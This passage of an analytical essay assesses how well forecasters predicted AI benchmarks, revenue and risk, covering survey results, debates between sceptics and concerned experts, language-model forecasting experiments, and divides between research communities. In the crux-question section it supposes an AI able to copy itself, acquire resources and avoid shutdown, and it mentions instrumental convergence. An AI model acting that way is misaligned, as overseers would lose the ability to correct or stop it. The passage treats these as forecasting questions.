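| FrontierMath | 2%; 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
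| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench. On OSWorld, it initially appeared to be about 6 points too low, but the miss grew to about 13 points when Epoch AI corrected the recorded score from 66.3 per cent to 72.6.

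Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category.

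Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within these ranges 70 to 87 per cent of the time on the benchmarks, which is good calibration, but only 58 per cent of the time on revenue. Only about a third of respondents gave valid ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

Professional AI forecasters did well. Ajeya Cotra came third. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that among colleagues who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Colleagues who stayed anonymous could have done worse. Lifland kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

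Optimism alone does not explain their results, because their largest leads over other respondents were on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern, where change was slower. But Vollmer was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, and the other two were too optimistic about RE-Bench.

The date of the forecast also mattered. Kokotajlo answered before o3 was announced and placed 8th among the 138 people who did so. Of the 40 people ahead of him overall, 33 answered after the announcement. An overall ranking that ignored the date would give them credit for information he did not have.

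These scores are weak evidence about AI timelines. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, but their average score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is very small and could easily be due to chance. People who agree about benchmark progress can also disagree about what it means for timelines. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects advanced AI to take decades, and an important reason he disagrees with Lifland is that he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

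### Which sources helped and which were stale

Several dozen respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI compared these rationales with the results. Past rates of improvement were a useful starting point. On RE-Bench, where the actual score was 1.13, people who predicted between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely on them. Those who predicted lower scores often gave no real reason, and one admitted to a naive guess. Some of the highest predictions exceeded 1.82, probably because those respondents had not considered that this was the theoretical maximum implied by information supplied with the survey.

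On Cybench, respondents whose forecasts were too low often ignored the trend and argued that the tasks looked hard. Some also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because evidence of hacking ability would bring unwelcome attention. This was a reasonable expectation, but the companies reported the scores anyway.

The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents started from 55 per cent on SWE-bench Verified when o3 had already reached 71.7 per cent. The crowd's forecast for that benchmark was still too high. Some respondents argued that companies were training models specifically for it and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach this range.

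Epoch AI is puzzled that the models' score did not reach 90 per cent. It doubts that faulty questions were the reason, citing estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the questions are faulty. But OpenAI's audit in February 2026 implied that at least one problem in six had tests that rejected correct solutions. The forecasters may therefore have judged the models' abilities more accurately than their forecasting score suggests.

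A company's own figure caused a different error on FrontierMath. Before o3, the median forecast was around 30 per cent below the final score. After OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, the median rose to around 10 per cent above it. Respondents were starting from OpenAI's figure, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's own tests, in which o3 never scored above 18.7 per cent.

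Knowing how FrontierMath was made did not prevent forecasting mistakes. In May 2025, a researcher at Epoch AI, which produces the benchmark, expected scores to clearly exceed 50 per cent by the end of the year and thought 75 per cent reasonable. Three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, so a system that could solve those should have scored about 75 per cent. The researcher now thinks that these levels do not reflect how difficult the problems are for AI, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer without a proper proof. On OSWorld, by contrast, knowing the technical details would have helped forecasters. Pessimists thought the tasks required visual skills that language models lacked, but a system could do many of them without using a graphical interface.

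The revenue forecast combined stale data with a poor guess about growth. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, when the correct total for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The miss therefore splits into two parts:

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4), or 1.9 ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The left side is how far revenue exceeded the forecast. The first factor on the right is the error in the baseline, and the second is the error in growth. Revenue grew 4.75-fold from the correct baseline, while the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. The two errors were about equally large. Epoch AI puts more weight on the growth error because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion.

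Respondents mostly doubted that AI could help experts invent new weapons threats, which was a fair reading of the evidence. But OpenAI would also raise its risk rating if a model gave real help to people with only basic training, and few respondents expected that either. Epoch AI notes that another study found biology experts and superforecasters making the same mistake, so specialist knowledge of biology was not enough to prevent it.

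### Predicting the result of a study

Predicting the result of an experiment is a narrower test of expertise. METR collected such forecasts for its 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19 per cent. Machine learning experts had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 38 per cent, economists by 39 per cent, and the developers themselves by 24 per cent.

The machine learning experts expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 62 minutes with it. The developers expected 76 minutes, and the actual time was 119. The machine learning experts were no more accurate than economists and less accurate than the developers. The trial had only 16 developers and used tools from early 2025, so it does not show that experts generally overestimate AI. It does show that they can be too optimistic, an error they had little chance to make in the benchmark contests of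 those years.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers on something closer to their daily work. Forecasters compared two ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and predicted which would score better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on about 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right 64.4 per cent of the time on the same questions.

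The difference came from training on thousands of comparisons whose results were known, not from access to papers. OpenAI's o3 could use the same search tool but had no training on past comparisons, and it did no better than chance. This fits Armstrong and Sotala's argument about feedback, since a researcher may see the results of only a few projects a year and rarely records which idea she expected to win.

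Both ideas in each pair were good enough to appear in a paper, so the comparison left out the poor ideas that experts, like the NeurIPS reviewers, may be best at rejecting. Choosing between two methods also differs from forecasting a whole field's progress, where many separate successes and failures average out.

### Early results for 2026

Some forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the benchmark's problems. The institute says this guarantees a final 2026 result of at least 33 per cent, so the best score reached the panel's 2030 forecast about four years early.

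Cotra ranked high for 2025 but made the same mistake in her 2026 predictions. She published them in mid-January, and by early March her forecast of METR's 50 per cent time horizon already looked too conservative. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she checks ten of her less numerical predictions with five months of the year left. She had thought that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After news of AI proving many obscure theorems, she decided that she had been wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

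The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own ten predictions from the year before as two hits, five partly right and three misses. One hit was the prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 did so for web development in July but did not lead overall, so a stricter judge might have called the prediction only partly right. The predictions had no probabilities, so the grades can't show whether the forecasters' confidence was justified.

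Mid-year results also make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. If someone predicts a top score of 60 per cent by December, a score of 70 in March proves the forecast too low, but we can't know whether it was too high until December. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project are running their survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its results won't show which forecasts were too high until the year has ended.

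## Experiments on whether information and debate improve forecasts

Contest results show which forecasters did well, but not whether they did well because of what they had read. Testing that requires changing what forecasters know and measuring how their forecasts change. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this in two projects, in which people who disagreed about AI exchanged arguments for weeks or months, but the two sides remained far apart. Researchers can also run a language model with and without access to news, and in those tests access clearly improved the forecasts.

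### Four months of argument

The institute planned the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 partly to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Superforecasters and experts first discussed the questions separately and then debated them together, with prizes for persuasive arguments.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 and 2.1 per cent.

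Several commentators blamed the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction. One participant noticed that discussion declined over the months. Another, Peter McCluskey, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. McCluskey also admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underestimating AI.

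The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the 38 settled questions did not indicate whose long-term views to trust, though with so few questions, a weak relationship could easily have gone undetected. There is also reason to expect little connection, because the settled questions on AI concerned how quickly systems would improve, and the two sides disagreed less about that than about extinction. For example, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached that standard in 2025, earlier than both groups forecast, but this is little evidence about whether advanced AI will be dangerous.

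### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which 22 participants from opposing sides worked to understand each other and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

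The sceptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of blog posts by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and other material that its staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

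The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of those six cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and they would probably have seen the same news without joining the project. The institute had no comparison group of similar people who stayed out of the debate, so it could not separate the effect of the arguments from that of the news.

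Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the opposing case closely matched the opponents' own. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

*The Most Important Century* is also the kind of unreviewed writing that forecasters commonly use. The project therefore tested whether such writing, along with many hours of discussion, would persuade sceptics, but not whether peer-reviewed research would.

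### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The organisers turned the most promising ideas into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four questions for forecasts of about an hour. Nearly all the questions would have answers by 2030.

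For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the chance of a catastrophe if the event did not happen, using the rule that the two cases must average out to the person's current forecast:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

Suppose Alice gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her forecast to 28 per cent if it did. If it didn't, she would have to lower her forecast to 15.7 per cent, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20.

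A good crux is one that a person expects to remove a lot of her uncertainty. For a probability *p*, the usual measure of uncertainty is H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when she is certain and highest at 50 per cent. The share that Alice expects the answer to remove is:

1 − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)] / H(0.20) ≈ 2.1%

Learning for certain whether a catastrophe will happen would remove 100 per cent of the uncertainty. Alice's 2.1 per cent, though small, is similar to the results for some of the concerned group's best questions. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's best question, the median was 5.3 per cent for the concerned group and 9.5 per cent for the sceptics.

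The table shows each group's median answers to four of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned; sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes; if no | Sceptics' risk if yes; if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%; 1% | 25%; 22.8% | 1%; 0.1% |
| Respected researchers in AI alignment revise their views of the risk | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32.4% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
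| Superforecasters revise their views of the risk | 30%; 5% | 28%; 16.7% | 1%; 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25%; 10% | 25%; 25% | 0.1%; 0.1% |

The question about AI copying itself was the best for bringing the two groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics said a yes would raise their estimate tenfold, but they gave that answer only a 1 per cent chance. Even then, their median would be 1 per cent and the other group's 25 per cent.

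Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. A confident sceptic must therefore expect to stay sceptical. The 5 per cent figure also applies to only one question, and participants did not forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened together.

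Even after studying the subject for weeks, both groups planned to give a lot of weight to whether their own peers changed their minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was about superforecasters' opinions, and the most informative of the 2030 questions for the concerned group was about alignment researchers' opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat a colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though some may just want to agree with their peers.

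Economic growth and many measures of AI capability turned out to be poor cruxes. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent in the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would cause at least one of several severe harms over the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30.

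Some of the disagreement was about more than AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived. A new paper on AI capabilities would not settle this kind of disagreement, though it might improve a forecast of the next benchmark score.

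Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents to find out when each side was right, which forecasters arguing about 2100 can't do. Agreement among the forecasters would not have shown that the debate had made them more accurate, because they could have converged on a wrong answer.

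### Switching a language model's sources on and off

Researchers can cut a language model off from its sources and ask it the same questions again, which they can't do with a person who remembers what she has read. Removing one part of a system to see how much worse it performs is called an ablation. *AIA Forecaster* reports several ablations of a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system has copies of a language model search for information independently, then combines their forecasts. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

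| Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (498 questions) | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| ForecastBench questions from prediction markets (76) | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Live prediction markets in August 2025 (64) | 0.361 | 0.100 |

Without search, the system scored worse on the live markets than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. The training data for OpenAI's o3 ends in May 2024, so the model needed search to get later news. Recent news was also unusually important because the live markets closed within 11 days of the forecasts.

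The quality of the search also mattered. With the weaker of two search services and a fixed set of queries, the system scored 0.122 on ForecastBench, hardly better than with no search. It did best with the stronger service when it could choose follow-up queries. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used simpler searches, found no benefit. An experiment on people could also miss a benefit if the organisers chose unhelpful reading.

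Earlier studies had also often given models the current market price, which summarises what other people know. *AIA Forecaster* reports that search improved a model's score from 0.116 to 0.085 without the price and from 0.103 to 0.075 with it, so search helped almost as much when the model had the price. The crowd's opinion and the system's own research therefore each seem to have improved the forecasts. The paper nonetheless argues that a price makes search much less valuable, because adding the price to a model without search closed about 42 per cent of the gap between searching and not searching.

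Tests on past questions are reliable only if the model can't see the answers. A model forecasting Alphabet's share price as if it were July 2024 might search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article about what happened in December. Search services can't always prevent this, because it is hard to tell when someone wrote or updated a page.

The Bridgewater team had a language model look for leaks of this kind and checked 502 of its decisions by hand. In that sample, the model had flagged 16 leaks and missed 9. The team estimated that about 1.65 per cent of all search results contained later information. The Brier score rose from 0.1159 to 0.1161 when they removed every suspicious response, and to 0.1166 when they instead replaced the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 50 per cent. Even the larger increase is less than a tenth of the benefit from search on ForecastBench.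 The live markets are a cleaner test because nobody knew the answers yet, but there were only 64 of them.

These results may not carry over to questions about AI capabilities. For many news questions, someone has already published the decisive fact. When Elon Musk announced that his company would release the Grok 4 model just after 4 July 2025, a prediction market on whether it would come out that year jumped to between 95 and 99 per cent. No article can supply the date when AI will be able to do a month of work, so a model forecasting it has to judge whether a trend will continue and what a benchmark really measures. In the test by Wen, Si and colleagues on research ideas, o3 could search for related papers and still did no better than chance.

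Search may be more useful when researchers have published a result that the crowd has not yet noticed, as with the two preprints that pointed to a higher MMLU score in 2022. An experiment could test this by giving a model only reviewed papers, only preprints or only company reports, all published after its training data ended, and scoring its forecasts on AI questions that are still open. The experiment would be cheap to run, though people might use the same sources differently from a model.

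### The experiment nobody has run

The equivalent experiment with people would randomly assign forecasters to four groups. One would read peer-reviewed papers, one preprints, one company reports, and the last would receive nothing new. Everyone would forecast the same AI questions before and after, and the organisers would score the forecasts a year or two later. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read papers probably differ from other forecasters in many ways.

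The group without new reading should spend as long on the questions as everyone else, since the readers might otherwise improve only because they had thought for longer. The organisers would also need to separate the effect of peer review from that of a paper's age, since reviewed papers are usually older. They could choose preprints from the same months, some later accepted by a conference and some rejected, without telling readers which were which.

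The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the effect:

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the difference in average Brier score that the experiment should detect, and *σ* is the standard deviation of scores between people. The values of *z* are 1.96 for a 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10:

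*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10² / 0.02² = 392

The 0.02 and 0.10 are assumptions that a pilot study would have to check. A difference of 0.02 is roughly the improvement from assigning 68 per cent, rather than 65 per cent, to every outcome that occurs.

Four groups of 392 make 1,568 people, about nine times as many as took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Comparing each of the three reading groups with the fourth makes a false positive more likely than a single comparison would, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 523 people per group, or roughly 2,100 in all. If reading helped people only as much as search helped the Bridgewater system on ForecastBench, a difference of 0.009, each group would need about 1,900 people even without the correction.

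Adjusting for the forecasts people made before the reading could reduce these sample sizes. If their earlier and later scores have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². An assumed correlation of 0.7 would cut 392 to about 200. The organisers of the LEAP panel could start more cheaply by randomly varying the background information they give with each question.

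More participants would not make up for a poor choice of questions. As in the 2022 tournament, people who were merely more optimistic could score well if AI progressed quickly. The experiment would therefore need to include questions on which optimists could score badly, such as how fast businesses adopt AI, and to run for several years in case one year was unusual.

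## Why machine learning research and AI forecasting grew apart

Forecasters in such an experiment would read papers that many of them seldom use. Machine learning researchers and AI forecasters mostly publish in different places, and no study appears to have measured how separate the two groups are. The closest evidence concerns AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, because people in that field write and read many of the forecasts. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) calls forecasting a common feature of AI safety research. But most safety researchers are not forecasters, so their separation from other AI researchers is only a rough guide to how separate forecasters are.

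### Studies of neighbouring communities

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum with 707 arXiv preprints in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a set of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and then sorted the texts into five clusters. Theoretical and AI governance work tended to appear on the forum, and applied work, such as research on language models, on arXiv.

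Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Steinhardt, both known for AI forecasting, appeared in different clusters. Kokotajlo had the most articles on governance (21), and Steinhardt had the most in the cluster that included language models (20).

The separation was a matter of degree, since there was no sharp boundary between the texts from the two sites. Kirchner and colleagues found that alignment preprints had grown about as fast as forum posts, after they trained a program to find recent papers missing from their collection. Without those papers, the collection had shown a sharp drop in preprints after 2019. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research.

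In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's forecasting, online community-building, safety research and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The 2024 study is descriptive, so it can't show how much closer forecasters are to this community than to machine learning researchers. Ahmed and colleagues also note that the community's members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

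The largest set of numbers concerns a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured collaboration between the two fields. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept 6,442 that matched their keyword lists and passed a check by a language model. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

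They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. With *S* for collaborations between two safety researchers, *E* for those between two ethics researchers and *C* for those that cross the divide, the three percentages fit together:

*S*/(*S* + *C*) = 0.735; *E*/(*E* + *C*) = 0.682; (*S* + *E*)/(*S* + *E* + *C*) = 0.831

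Of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 49 of every 100 collaborations would have been between the two fields.

Some of the study's other results are weaker than they look. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields, and the percentages above agree exactly with each other only if Roytburg and Miller excluded them or assigned them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the field labels were shuffled at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide.

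Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that defining the two fields differently could change their numbers. Because they excluded preprints and reports, their network leaves out much of AI forecasting.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested what AI experts know about safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. One question covered "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the participants, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the term. Another 21 per cent knew it fairly well or well, which the abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.

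Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from machine learning. For example, 43 per cent knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. The survey therefore measured ordinary specialisation as well as a gap between communities. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine learning than the others, but the main comparison seems to have included only seven of them, since all their average scores are multiples of one seventh.

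Forty-two per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 per cent thought existing machine learning methods could produce it. Safety researchers agreed with the second claim more than academics did, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale compared with 2.40. Some respondents also rejected trend extrapolation, a standard forecasting method. After reading a passage that extended recent trends, one compared it to Kurzweil's reasoning, and another insisted that trends can't be used to predict the future.

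### The price of bold predictions

AI researchers had reason to be wary of forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had not delivered on its promises, and Britain cut most of its AI funding. American agencies also made cuts in the 1970s. A second boom, in programs that imitated human specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s. In 2005, the New York Times reported that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as dreamers.

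It is harder to show that these setbacks kept researchers from forecasting. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Both were talking about attitudes to people who worry about catastrophic risk, so academics may have objected to that group's conclusions or manner more than to forecasting itself.

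AI Impacts got a normal response rate to its surveys, so researchers do forecast when asked privately. Old disappointments, if they had any effect, probably changed what researchers volunteered in public. AI Impacts guessed that public predictions gave somewhat earlier dates than survey answers, as we would expect if cautious researchers were less likely than optimists to make public predictions.

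### Separate meetings

People who wanted to build general AI set up their own venues. Ben Goertzel and others held a workshop in 2006, then started an annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Researchers could present work on general AI without persuading sceptical reviewers at the large conferences, but they also heard less from those sceptics. The new venues were probably as much a result of the separation as a cause, because these researchers would not have needed them if the rest of the field had already welcomed their work.

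According to *AI Development for the Public Interest*, AI safety, by contrast, still had no independent conference in 2021 and held its workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and other large AI conferences. Safety researchers who attended were therefore in regular contact with machine learning researchers, and separate conferences can't explain much of the distance between the two groups.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the leading society of AI researchers, examined AI's long-term future in 2008–09. Its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel and chaired it with Bart Selman. The members met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Their summary that August reported general scepticism that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They also called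 for more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems.

Leading researchers were thus willing to discuss the question. Their doubts may have discouraged younger colleagues from working on it, though no evidence of this has turned up. The panel produced no timeline that anyone could later score or update. The best-known timelines of the following years came from research organisations and foundations outside academic machine learning.

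### Careers and speed

Academic machine learning rewards work other than forecasting. Conference reviewers look for new results, and they have no way to check a forecast about 2040. A young researcher needs publications within a few years, long before such a forecast could prove right. These incentives may plausibly lead academics to avoid forecasting, but direct evidence is scarce. Steinhardt, who did run forecasting contests as an academic, reported the results on his blog.

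There are also obstacles on the safety researchers' side. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons that those outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy, and that nobody wanted to do it. None of these reasons implies that conference reviewers' feedback would have been useless.

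Academic publishing can also be too slow for AI researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers.

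If so, people's timelines influence where they publish. Those who expect AGI soon have a reason to use forums and blogs, while those who expect it late can wait for a journal. Someone who reads only one kind of outlet could then see a skewed range of forecasts, even if all the forecasters had the same evidence. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be easy to compare the dates forecast in journal articles with those in forum posts from the same year.

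### Philanthropy and forums

Forecasting could grow outside universities because foundations paid for it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, published the reports by Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson and funded the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned experts. It also ran an essay contest on AI. Entries listed by the funding platform Manifund include one on the odds of AGI by 2043 and another on uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk.

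Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to transformative AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. That total covers much more than forecasting. US government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so many organisations in the field depend on a small circle of donors, often with ties to effective altruism.

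This money let people forecast AI full time, but it is much harder to say whether it affected the dates they predicted. A foundation that takes early AGI seriously will attract applicants who do too, even if it never asks for a particular answer. However, Open Philanthropy also paid for sceptics to spend weeks arguing against concerns that many of its staff held, which suggests that it wanted more than agreement.

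Forums gave this work an audience. The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018, replacing a smaller site from around 2015. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the founders wanted a place where leading alignment researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join them. Discussion there is quick and often detailed, but full membership requires the trust of existing members. Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally is not enough to gain membership, and that newcomers can earn members' trust by posting good work on LessWrong.

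Outside researchers can read the forum, but they have to build a reputation within the community before they can take part on equal terms, and some don't want to. Krueger wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead established academics to conclude that its users are overconfident and know little. Forums therefore brought forecasters closer together but put off some academics, as Thorstad had complained.

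### What companies stopped publishing

Around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind became much stricter about what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of their comments concerned appearances rather than scientific merit. The employee said the process also affected which projects people began, because few want to spend months on work they may never be able to publish.

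The number of papers tells a less dramatic story. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) tracks AI preprints on arXiv by the kind of institution behind them. Industry output grew by about 13 per cent in 2022, 48 per cent in 2023 and 56 per cent in 2024. Academic output grew by 21, 54 and 54 per cent. Over the three years, that makes:

Industry: 1.13 × 1.48 × 1.56 ≈ 2.6-fold

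Academia: 1.21 × 1.54 × 1.54 ≈ 2.9-fold

Companies as a whole therefore published far more papers in 2024 than in 2021, though their output grew slightly less than universities' did. But "industry" includes thousands of firms that do not build the most capable models. A leading company can also publish as many papers as before while leaving out how it trained its newest system. The counts rule out a general decline in company publishing, but not the selective secrecy the former employee described.

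Secrecy also came too late to have started the separation. General-AI researchers had their own conference by 2008, and the Alignment Forum was four years old by 2022. Since then, secrecy has probably changed who has the best information. University researchers and independent forecasters lack access to the newest systems, and a forecaster with friends at a leading company may now know more about progress there than a professor who reads every paper. That makes social ties more valuable to forecasters and reduces the value of published research.

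### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how confidence in a technology varied with people's distance from it. The engineers who produced the knowledge had doubts because they had seen the tests and the judgement calls behind the figures. People committed to the missile programme who had not done this work were more confident. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons were the least certain. Plotted against distance, uncertainty dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

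| Distance from the work | In missile guidance | Certainty | Possible counterpart in AI |
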